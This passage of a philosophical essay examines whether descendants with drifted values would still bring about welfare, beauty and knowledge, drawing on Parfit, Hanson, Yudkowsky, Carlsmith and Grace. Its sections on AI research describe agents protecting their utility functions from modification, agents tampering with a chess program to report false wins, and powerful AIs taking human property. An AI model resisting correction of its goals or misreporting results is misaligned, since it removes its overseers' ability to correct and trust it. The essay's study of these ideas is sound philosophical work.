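The road builders never look at paintings, but suppose they enjoy the sight of a long, straight road at dawn, even if they don't think the enjoyment matters. They then fulfil the hope that people will enjoy looking at things, but not the hope that somebody will go on enjoying Vermeer. If appreciation is part of beauty, as Moore came to think, keeping every Vermeer safe in a locked museum would do little to preserve beauty.

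Voorhoeve gives the example of a woman who ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her and plans a birthday dinner at her favourite fish restaurant. By her birthday, she prefers steak. She loses nothing by going to a steak house instead, because all she wanted from the dinner was to enjoy it. For people who value beauty only for the enjoyment it gives, a change of taste is likewise harmless as long as the sights available change with it. The only danger is a mismatch between the two, for instance if the road builders had to live among Vermeers and never saw a road.

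We can't tell from people's behaviour whether they think of beauty like this. Voorhoeve also imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same degree. One would gladly exchange his taste for fine food for a taste for music, provided he had enough music to enjoy, but the other would refuse. Someone who only watched them eat couldn't detect this difference. Similarly, two people might spend every Sunday in front of the same Vermeer, though only one of them thinks that anything would be lost if everybody came to prefer roads.

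Many people probably hope for something in between. They would like future people to enjoy things that have some of the qualities they admire in Vermeer, such as skill, proportion, or being worth a second look. The road builders might meet this standard quite well. A viaduct can be well proportioned, and an experienced builder may see more in it every year. If nobody looked at paintings any more, that would be a loss, but perhaps not a much greater one than when one great style of painting gives way to another.

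Successors whose tastes we couldn't follow at all are harder to judge. Barnett quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said that optimists imagine artificial descendants spreading through the universe and "doing their weird-AI-analog of art". Christiano thought it was just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing its analogue of maximising profit. Whether the analogue of art would count as beautiful by present standards depends on why we call it art. If it shows skill and rewards attention, even attention that only an AI could give, some people today would be glad of it. If we call it art only because the AIs do it when they have finished their other work, we have no more reason to be glad of it than of PepsiCo's profits.

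### What useful knowledge leaves out

True beliefs are useful for almost any aim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives examples: knowing local geography helps people get to work on time, knowing mechanics helps them build vehicles, and knowing the usual weather helps them plant at the right time of year. The road builders need to know about geography, mechanics and weather too, as well as the chemistry of tarmac. If present people value only true belief, road builders who pursue knowledge just as a means may have plenty of what present people value.

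But most people who value knowledge don't value all of it equally. Suppose the road builders record the weight of every stone in every road and its distance from the next stone. If we counted true sentences, they might be the most knowledgeable society in history. Treanor (2012) examines a similar, well-known argument from epistemology in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*. Imagine an inquirer who could learn only one of two truths: the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, or that stars form when huge clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. The inquirer would choose the one about stars. Many philosophers conclude that inquiry aims at important or interesting truth, not just truth.

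Treanor collects several versions of this argument. William Alston noted that if we wanted only to learn as many truths as possible, we could not do better than to memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. He suspected that most of us would think the scientific beliefs better. On this view, the register of stones, like a telephone directory, contains many truths but little worth knowing.

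Treanor thinks the argument fails because counting sentences is a poor way to measure truth. An inquirer would rather learn that a man called Affan has both a son and a daughter than learn only about the daughter, simply because the first contains more truth. The word "and" makes the difference obvious here, but in other sentences it is harder to see. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. The sentence about stars also contains many truths, about hydrogen, clouds, gravity and collapse. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle, except that swigs vary much less in size. So perhaps the inquirer prefers the sentence about stars to the one about sand only because it contains more truth.

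This affects whether the value of our descendants' knowledge depends on anyone's interests. Alston mentions the usual qualification that inquirers want truths about matters "of interest or importance to us". If "us" means whoever is inquiring, the register counts as significant knowledge for the road builders, who find it fascinating, but if it means present people, the register counts for very little. If Treanor is right, we may not need the qualification. We could say that one society knows more than another without mentioning what either finds interesting, and the road builders could do well by learning a great deal about anything. In a later chapter, *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error* (2020), Treanor attributes the worry that some truths are worth more than others to a mistaken picture of how we measure knowledge.

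Treanor's objection is a good one, but it may not describe what people value. Suppose we had a sound way of measuring truth, and a complete theory of gravel contained exactly as much truth as a complete theory of the stars. I suspect most people would still prefer their descendants to have the theory of the stars. If so, they value knowledge of certain subjects, such as the origin of the universe or the history of humanity, and not only knowledge in general. Road builders who had lost interest in those subjects would then know less of what people today think matters, however much they knew about gravel.

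Useful knowledge also tends to leave out understanding, which some philosophers regard as distinctively valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*. A road builder with a reliable table of how much load each gravel bears doesn't have to know why. The table is enough for repairing old roads, but more ambitious builders who want to build on the seabed, where nobody has tested any gravel, will need to know why it works. Even they have no practical reason to study Etruscan burial customs.

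People who value knowledge for its own sake may value *understanding* the stars, whatever led someone to study them. In that case, road builders who learned astronomy only to navigate would do just as well as an astronomer who loved it. Or they may value *wondering* about the stars and trying to find out about them. Descendants cannot do this without being curious, just as they cannot be friends without caring about anyone.

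### Broad and narrow descriptions

For each of the three objects, what descendants must have in common with us depends on how we describe what we value:

| Object | How we describe it | What descendants must share | How well it survives drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | People get what they want | Nothing except having wants | Very well |
| Welfare | People's lives feel good | The capacity for good experiences, but no particular values | Well, unless their aims make them miserable or unfeeling |
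| Welfare | People have the goods on a list | The attitudes that some of the goods contain, such as affection | Fairly well, though some goods may go |
| Beauty | People enjoy looking at something | Enjoyment of some sights | Well |
| Beauty | People enjoy things that show skill or repay attention | An eye for some of the same qualities | Fairly well |
| Beauty | People appreciate what we find beautiful | Much of our taste | Badly |
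| Knowledge | People know what is useful for their aims | Nothing except having aims that call for knowledge | Very well |
| Knowledge | People understand the matters we think significant | Some of our interests, or aims that require the same understanding | Partly |
| Knowledge | People inquire out of curiosity | Curiosity | Badly, if curiosity fades |

If we describe what we value more broadly, any descendants who met the narrower description still meet the broader one, and usually others do too. For example, anyone who appreciates Vermeer enjoys looking at something, but many people who don't appreciate Vermeer could too.

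This may tempt people who worry about value drift to describe their values more and more broadly. A woman could say that she only wants things to go as whoever is there would like. She would then have no reason to fear the road builders, or unfeeling paperclip makers who got their paperclips, but she would probably no longer be describing what she cares about. To check, she can think of the strangest future her description allows and ask whether it would satisfy her. If a galaxy of unfeeling paperclip makers seems no better to her than an empty one, she should add that somebody has to be conscious. If she imagines people who enjoy blank walls because of a drug, and she doesn't care how much they enjoy them, then she wanted more from beauty than enjoyment.

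People can also describe their values too narrowly. A man might say he wants his great-grandchildren to love Schubert, then realise he would be just as pleased if they loved a composer who hasn't been born yet. An anti-realist can only work out how broad his description ought to be by considering cases like this and seeing what he would mind losing, because he can't appeal to an independent fact about it.

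Some disagreements about the future may come from how narrowly people define what they value. Barnett suspected that Rohin had in mind a much narrower kind of utilitarianism than his own, and one more easily damaged by changes to the world. Ryan pointed out that two agents could both sincerely want to create as many good experiences as possible and still disagree about which experiences were best. By one agent's standards, the other might produce a hundredth of the value or less with the same computers.

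## How people bring about things they do not value

Most people who look after old forests love them. They notice when a disease reaches the oaks, spend weekends clearing ditches and object when somebody proposes a road. If descendants cared about other things, they would presumably do less of this. This is the main support for the causal premise that people who aim at other things bring about less of what present values rank highly. The view that every drift in values is a loss depends on that premise.

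It seems right to presume that people who love a thing will look after it more reliably than people who protect it for another reason. They will make sacrifices for it and keep looking after it when circumstances change, while the others may stop when their reason disappears. But there are many exceptions. For example, most people eat bread baked by strangers, few of whom care whether they eat.

### Why agents protect their goals

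Research on artificial intelligence has made the presumption more exact. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes, from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal. An agent that could foresee such a change would consider it terrible, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had.

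Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses something to do in the world, and it can also choose the utility function that it will use from then on. A utility function *u* gives every possible history a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. By the agent's original utility function *u*₁, a plan is worth the expected value of

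*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories up to each successive step.

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug allows it to type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It types the command, because every later step will score 1 and the total will be 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible.
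- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to the command and might type it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how its later self will behave. It leaves its goal alone, because a player that gets full marks for losing will win fewer games.

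Everitt and colleagues prove that the last result is general. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy by *u*₁, every later policy it gives itself will also be the best possible by *u*₁, at least in situations that actually arise. If it chose a successor policy that would act worse after some observation, the expected total would be lower than if it had kept its original policy, because every observation has some chance of occurring. The choice would therefore not have been the best one. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the changes it has made. It doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

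A generation that could choose its successors and foresee what they would do would be in much the same position as the realistic agent. The theorem concerns how well later policies serve the original goal, and a successor can serve a goal without having it, so it doesn't follow that the generation should choose successors who share its values. Everitt and colleagues note that, at least for agents that can't modify themselves, any behavior is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives full marks to exactly that behavior. For example, a chess agent could safely hand over to a successor whose sole aim was to please the audience, if only wins pleased the audience.

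Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal about its own goal, such as maximising the time its stored utility function is zero, which it could achieve only by rewriting itself. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and reveal it to its rivals as a deterrent, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

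People have ordinary reasons to change what they care about. A selfish man may want to become compassionate. Someone in love may try to care about whatever the other person cares about, to please them. A couple who decide to have a child usually expect to love it for its own sake, although they can't love it yet and may not even be fond of children. Few people would call them irrational for failing to protect their present goals.

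All of this concerns agents that can choose their own future goals. A generation has much less control over what later generations will want, and most of the ways descendants could serve present values without holding them don't require anyone to have planned it.

### Self-interest and exchange

Adam Smith observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest rather than benevolence. A customer who pays for bread gives a baker who wants money a reason to make it, even if the baker does not care about bread at all.

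Forethought applies this to the world's wealth. Hardly anyone has ever tried to make all of humanity rich, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people can each gain by cooperating for their own benefit. Descendants who cared only about themselves and their families might produce a great deal of welfare in the same way. This works better for welfare than for most goods, since nearly everybody, presumably including the astroturf enthusiasts, wants some for themselves and will pay for it, for example by hiring doctors.

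But the baker bakes because somebody wants bread. If nobody wanted forests, no customer would pay for them, and nobody would preserve them out of self-interest. Forethought makes a similar point about things that may be valuable without being good for anyone, such as nature and beauty. It also thinks self-interest would not be enough even to secure welfare, because selfish people would have no reason to create other good lives and might create beings with bad lives, such as digital servants, if that suited them.

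They might also miss the best possible experiences. A bat can't understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and Forethought suggests that the people who could bring about the best experiences may likewise be unable to have them. At most, those people could create another kind of being to enjoy them, but they would have no self-interested reason to do so.

Forethought describes two views that, if both are true, might make self-interest nearly enough. The first is that only the total amount of welfare matters. The second is that anyone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise it as good. People pursuing their own interests would then tend to converge on the same excellent experiences. Forethought sees some merit in these views but thinks nobody should be confident of them. An anti-realist will reject the second as it stands, because it treats goodness as something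 in the experience that people discover.

These limits matter most if we compare the future with the best attainable one, as Forethought does. It grants that a world run on self-interest could become "staggeringly better" than today's and still achieve only a fraction of what is possible. Selfish descendants compare better with a future in which values never changed, because people today are fairly selfish too. For example, most bakers already work for money, so a change in what they care about may make little difference to the supply of bread.

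### By-products

Some things help with almost any purpose. Forethought suggests that whatever people in the future want, their plans will probably involve acquiring knowledge, spreading life and complex systems, and achieving feats of engineering. If people today value any of these for its own sake, their descendants will produce some of it as a by-product, as the road builders do when they study geology to find out where a road will sink.

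People who produce something only as a by-product may not produce very much of it. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who finds it useful to be well read. Bob presumably stops buying books when another would be more trouble than it is worth to him, while Alice keeps buying and ends up with far more, including many she will never read. Alice does better if we measure how many books each of them owns, but if what we value is people reading, Bob may do as well as she does. By-products therefore fall short mainly when people today want more of something than anyone later has a use for.

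By-products are also unreliable, because people's uses for things change. Bob might get rid of his library once he had a good enough search engine. In the story of the plastic trees, technology holds the soil and absorbs carbon, so people who had kept forests only for those purposes would no longer need them. People who loved forests would still have a reason to keep them.

Forethought expects better technology to weaken agreement between people with different values. Today almost everyone favours physical health, whether they think welfare consists in pleasure or in satisfied preferences, because health helps with both. Once everyone is healthy, they will have to decide what to do next. A life designed entirely for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and people who care about satisfied preferences would see little point in that.

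Competition could remove valued activities that do not pay. Suppose two firms are alike except that workers in one spend two hours a day singing. If the singing adds nothing to output, the other firm can charge less and grow faster, and eventually there may be very little singing left, even if everybody loves it. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which the owners of emulated workers would adjust the workers' moods to whatever made them most productive. Forethought mentions the more general risk that evolutionary forces will determine the long-term future without anyone choosing it, and notes that this could happen even if nearly everyone held the same moral view.

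So keeping our values would not be enough to save the singing. The firms or the workers would also need a way to agree on limits to the competition. Still, they are more likely to look for one if they care about singing, so value drift could make the problem harder to solve.

Ryan's objection to Barnett also applies to by-products, since people who aim at something else will probably create far less enjoyment than people who aim at enjoyment. The objection is convincing for someone who wants as much enjoyment as possible. It is weaker for someone who would be satisfied if the people who exist mostly enjoyed their lives, because contented road builders would meet that standard even if no one aimed at enjoyment.

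### Buying what others do not value

People who don't value a thing may still supply it if someone pays them. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire with a passion for Roman coins that show Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he might acquire most of these coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if one person in a thousand still loved forests, those few might save far more than a thousandth of them, provided everyone else was happy to sell.

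Philosophers call an exchange moral trade when at least one side makes it to improve the world. Someone can pay to set a caged bird free, or buy a plot in the Amazon so that nobody clears it. Both sides may have moral motives. For example, a woman who cares a lot about recycling might agree to stop dropping litter if her neighbour, who hates litter, agrees to recycle.

In Forethought's most ambitious example, two groups divide up the universe. Most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The first group could have the whole Milky Way, which would be more than enough for its purposes, and the second could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trades like this depend on differences between people. Some may care where their resources are, when they get them, or how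 much risk they run, while others don't mind.

People with different values can sometimes pool their resources instead of dividing them. One group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they could agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Suppose that each group controls half of the resources, and that using all of them for its own aim would be worth 100 by its standards. If the groups act separately, each gets 50. If they pool their resources, and the shared society achieves, for each aim, a fraction *k* of what a society devoted only to that aim would have achieved, each group gets 100*k*. Both gain whenever *k* is more than one half. With *k* = 0.9, for example, each gets 90.

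This calculation assumes that each group values twice the resources twice as much, without limit. Forethought thinks that large gains between such groups are unlikely, because each will want to turn everything into what it values most, and an arrangement that is ideal for one will probably serve the other poorly. In that case *k* will be close to a half or below it, and the groups might as well use their resources separately. A group with more modest wants is much easier to bargain with, because the others can give it nearly everything it wants while giving up little themselves.

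Similar values don't always make it easier for two sides to trade. In another of Forethought's examples, two people both care about worship but worship different gods, and no act of worship will serve both. Either could probably make a better bargain with an environmentalist, perhaps by holding services in a protected wood. A minority that still held our values might therefore find it easier to trade with descendants who loved astroturf than with descendants who loved forests but wanted them all to consist of a different kind of tree than we do.

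The minority must also be willing to spend its money. Forethought is cautious about expecting this, even of very rich descendants, who seem likely to run out of uses for more houses long before they run out of good to do. It puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a return of 5 per cent. Their philanthropy amounts to about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Selfish wishes can also be hard to exhaust, for example if someone wants to collect galaxies or see more and more shrines to himself.

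Trade can preserve a value only if someone still holds it and has something to offer in return. Forethought points out that if only a few people have power, the right values are less likely to be represented among them. But under majority rule, the majority might ban something that a minority treasures, even if the majority doesn't especially care about it.

### Threats

Anyone who knows what other people care about can use that knowledge to harm them. Suppose a man cares greatly about animals and a woman doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless he gives her money. Forethought observes that whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world worse than if she had never existed. If bad things count for more than good ones, as many people think, carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. People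 with moral scruples may be unwilling to make threats themselves, which puts them at a disadvantage, and they could lose most of what they have to extortion.

In this situation, valuing something puts it in danger. If nobody minded what happened to animals, nobody could gain anything by threatening to mistreat them. But nobody would protect them from neglect either, and neglect and indifference now seem to harm far more animals than blackmail does.

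One defence against threats is to become someone who never gives in. Parfit describes two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. Neither can deceive the other. The slave changes his character so that he ignores all threats, which makes them useless, and he goes free. One day the other man forgets about the change and repeats his old threat to get a coconut. The former slave ignores him, and the bomb goes off. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire this disposition but not to act on it at the end. A minority that refused, on behalf of animals, to give in to any blackmail would take a similar gamble, except that the animals would suffer if it went wrong.

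Law might be a better defence, but Forethought is not sure that people with different values would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people worry too much about whether future beings will share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that what matters most in the long run is a law that everyone can accept, which keeps the peace and lets people deal with one another to their mutual advantage. He says we should tolerate robots with a wide range of values so long as they are capable and obey the law. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he doesn't deny that values make a difference, but he thinks an obsession with how much "their" values differ from "ours" distracts people from more useful precautions, such as having the two groups live intermingled, so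 that many alliances include members of both, and having them use the same institutions to keep the peace.

This argument is strong when applied to what people want for themselves. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, agrees that if you value your own pleasure and I value mine, it generally doesn't matter to me if you come to prefer croquet. We only need to stay out of each other's way, or trade. But if you wanted *me* to have pleasure, that would in principle be far better for me than trading with you. The reply compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of having everyone in it long to please you.

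Hanson's argument is weaker for things that people value for their own sake, such as forests. The law can protect a woman's ownership of a wood she loves, but when she dies, it will also protect her heirs' right to cut it down. Lawmakers could protect the wood itself, but as Clark's shrinking forest illustrates, voters can overturn that protection at the next election, and people who don't care about woods have little reason to oppose the change.

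The law might not protect owners either, if others became much more powerful. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the thought that creatures able to take people's property would do so whenever

*V* − *C* > *P*,

where *V* is the value of the property to them, *C* is the cost of stealing it, and *P* is the value of anything that its owner might produce with it. If the powerful become more efficient, *V* rises and *P* does not. The writer once thought that law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they are, but later became somewhat more hopeful.

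Hanson's advice about common institutions suggests one reason for hope. If powerful creatures rely on the same courts to settle disputes among themselves, then robbing the weak may make their own property less secure, which would add to *C*. How much is hard to say, because the powerful might easily agree on a law that protected only creatures above a certain level of power.

A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* objected that if we could build robots to value obedience to the law, we could presumably also give them other values. This objection is reasonable where people design their successors, but it applies less well to human descendants, whom nobody designs. Parents and teachers who can't be sure of passing on a love of forests may have more success passing on a habit of respecting other people's property, because that habit is useful to people with many different values.

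### Aims that people achieve better without holding them

Parfit says hedonists have long known that happiness is harder to achieve when people aim at it, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. Someone absorbed in work or in another person is often happier than someone who keeps checking whether they are happy. Descendants who had stopped caring about happiness might therefore be happier than people who pursue it, and people today who value happiness should be pleased by that.

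Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who believes that her life goes well to the extent that she is happy. Her strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also leads her to work so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and is depressed for a time. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But to stop overworking altogether, she would have to care much less about her books, and then she would find writing boring and be even less happy. So she is happiest overall with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own happiness.

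Kate still values happiness, however. The example suggests that happiness shouldn't be her strongest desire, not that she shouldn't desire it at all. If writing began to make her miserable, her desire for happiness would give her a reason to look for other work, which she wouldn't have if she cared only about her books.

People can also do worse because others see what motivates them. In another of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only passing driver a large reward for a lift, which he can pay only when he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Both know that once he is home he will have no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him there. He would have served his own interests better if he had cared about keeping promises.

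Parfit extends the point to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that say our ultimate aim should be that outcomes be as good as possible. He imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who always try to do whatever would make the outcome best. He thinks most of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, so there might be much less happiness even if they never made a mistake. They would probably also make mistakes. For example, a person who wants somebody dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best, so it is safer if people are strongly disposed not to kill.

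If Parfit is right, someone who cares about total happiness has reason to prefer descendants who love their friends and their work to descendants who are devoted to total happiness. But he also notes that there are few pure do-gooders, so their bad effects may never occur, and value drift that removed all of them might not improve matters much.

An aim is self-effacing if people achieve it better by not holding it. Parfit denies that being self-effacing is a fault in a theory, because a theory can be the best one even if it would be better for people to believe something else. Anti-realists can say something similar about values without calling any of them true. A mother who wants her son to be happy can hope, without contradicting herself, that he will be too interested in other things to think about happiness.

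Wanting to be happy can interfere with the absorption that makes people happy, but few values are likely to be self-effacing in this way. Loving forests doesn't interfere with planting trees, so someone who cares about forests can't expect descendants who care about something else to take better care of them.

Even when an aim is self-effacing, somebody may have to go on holding it. Parfit supposes that everybody believes consequentialism and decides that the outcome would be better if they all believed an improved version of ordinary morality. They change their beliefs, perhaps by hypnosis, and bring up the next generation differently. For this to work, they have to forget why they did it. The results are good at first, but later the world changes, and some part of the new morality makes a nuclear war more likely. Nobody revises the morality, because nobody remembers that people adopted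 it for its effects. Parfit says that once "the cord is cut", the long-term consequences could be much worse.

As a precaution, Parfit suggests that a few people should keep the old belief, along with evidence of how everyone else came to lose it. They would do nothing unless the new morality became disastrous, in which case they could reveal the evidence. Most people would then give up their moral beliefs on learning that these came from self-deception. The philosopher Bernard Williams disliked having a theory for an enlightened few, and called it "Government House" consequentialism because it treats the majority like the natives of a colony. Parfit replies that the few need not live in Government House or have any special status.

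Williams also claimed that a moral theory would stop being effective once nobody believed it. Parfit answers that the beliefs people had adopted because of the theory could last, and so could the good results of those beliefs. This seems right, and it applies to values too. A generation that cared about happiness might bring up its children to love things that would make them happy, and the children could benefit long after everyone had forgotten the reason. But the effects would last only as long as circumstances suited them, which is why Parfit wants a few people to remember.

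A small group that kept a society's original values would find it harder to correct other people's values than their beliefs. Suppose people who cared about happiness taught their descendants to love building roads, because the work was then healthy and sociable, and left behind a small group who still cared about happiness. Centuries later the work has become miserable, and the group publishes the old records. Someone who believed roads were sacred might lose her faith when she read them. But a road builder who simply loves roads has no belief for the records to undermine. She could accept everything in them, agree that she would be happier doing something else, and keep building roads.

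## How much is lost when values differ

The road builder who reads the old records and keeps building will use up time and materials that present people would rather have spent on something else. Judged by present people's values, the loss could be anything from a small disappointment to nearly everything worth having. Some writers on artificial intelligence think it would usually be nearly everything. In their view, slightly different values and great skill in acting on them are enough for descendants to produce a worthless future, even if they aren't cruel.

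### The fragility of value

*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case that a great deal is lost when values differ. Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail, including the standards people use to revise their morals.

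Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. In each case, he thinks that losing one value leaves almost nothing of value. He makes this claim about more than one value, but not about all of them.

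Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless. Most agents trying to get as much as possible of something would explore for a while and then keep using the best option they had found. The human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us. Anti-realists should find this easy to accept, since they don't believe in an independent standard that the mind could discover.

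Yudkowsky also answers people who think it narrow-minded to want the future to share human values. He would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he couldn't understand. But wanting a strange and varied future is itself a value, which only some humans have, and a machine whose only goal was paperclips wouldn't have it. People who say they would let the future go its own way usually imagine conscious beings who learn, choose and enjoy different things. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such a future if no one with influence wants it.

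This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have no preferences about the distant future. It is less convincing as an argument that somebody must want variety. Yudkowsky relies on a general rule that valuable things appear because someone who values them acts to create them. This is too strong, since nobody set out to give the world thousands of languages. The rule is more plausible for his own examples, in which a single mind controls everything and has no customers, rivals or neighbours whose wishes it must consider.

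### Rankings that agree until someone optimises hard

In another essay from the series on otherness and control, Carlsmith tries to explain why a slight difference in values should matter so much. Suppose two agents rank futures similarly, so that among the options people ordinarily face, they usually favor the same ones. A far more powerful agent can search a far larger range of possibilities, including arrangements of matter that nobody has considered, and there the two rankings may no longer agree. If they are completely unrelated there, we should expect the best possible future by one ranking to be about as good, by the other, as a future picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone values.

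Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to show how values that agree on everyday choices can lead to very different outcomes when people have enough power. Between two stations on the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, it makes no difference which line you take, but further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Given enough power, Alexander suggests, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

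Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the rankings diverge. This gap is large, since people can disagree about how much more welfare matters than beauty and still choose much the same future, however powerful they are.

If the argument does work, it applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition, or with wonderful experiences that had no contact with reality, so by Yudkowsky's standards their values would ruin the future. One person's values can also change a little after reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self with the future.

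If a slight difference in values is enough to cause a great loss, handing the future to almost any living person would be about as bad as handing it to descendants whose values had drifted. The danger of slight differences would therefore be an odd reason to worry about value drift in particular. There would be no shared present values to preserve, because billions of people would each have their own values and reason to fear one another's.

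Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would produce a future much better than paperclips, and that much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with total control. People have never had identical values, but because power is divided, they have mostly not had to find out what their neighbours would do with total control. He doesn't think dividing power is enough, though, because a world shared between lovers of staples and lovers of thumbtacks might not be much better than one full of paperclips.

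In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett objects to the idea that adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for us. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each new person reduces their share of power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This is a reasonable objection to fearing every difference in values. But new people have little power and need to cooperate, so we can't infer from this example what would happen if one of them could rearrange the galaxy.

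### A theorem about omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that hard optimisation does harm when a person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes of the world they care about. In their model, the person always prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot keeps improving the attributes in its goal. Lowering any other attribute frees resources for this, so if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

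How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are possible and worth at least *u* to the person must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then for any *u* and any incomplete goal, the robot will eventually push utility to *u* or below. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed.

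Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the set is compact if three things are true:

- The utility gained from an attribute, relative to its cost in resources, never rises as the attribute increases and eventually shrinks towards zero.
- The benefits of different attributes simply add up, and so do their costs.
- The cost of a little more of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

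"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement, it will end up with about 7.1 of each and reduce the other two to zero, the lowest they can go. The total is then 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best.

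Leaving out half of what the designer cares about loses less than a third of the attainable utility if the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. The loss is unlimited only if they can fall far below it. Knowledge can't fall below complete ignorance, but a life can contain enough pain to be worse than no life at all. Descendants who stopped caring about suffering could therefore do much more damage, by our present values, than descendants who stopped caring about astronomy.

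Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can leave every attribute its goal omits as it is, or the person can keep revising the goal to cover whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. Revision works only if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state. People can't revise their descendants' goals after their own deaths, so the nearest they can come is the first remedy, such as a law that keeps a forest as it is.

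### Missing noses

Yudkowsky's examples and the theorem both concern values that are missing altogether. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) thinks we can learn little from this about smaller differences. By the same reasoning, human faces are "fragile", because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a computer trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever does. Grace guesses that in 2009 people expected to write human values down by hand, and so might have forgotten one, such as boredom. She can't describe a slight difference that would be disastrous, and doubts that a slightly different concept of justice or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy would be.

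People's values also differ, even after careful thought. An artificial successor whose values fell within the human range would therefore be no worse, on average, than some other person in charge. Grace concedes that this could still be a great loss for someone whose own values would have led to a far better future.

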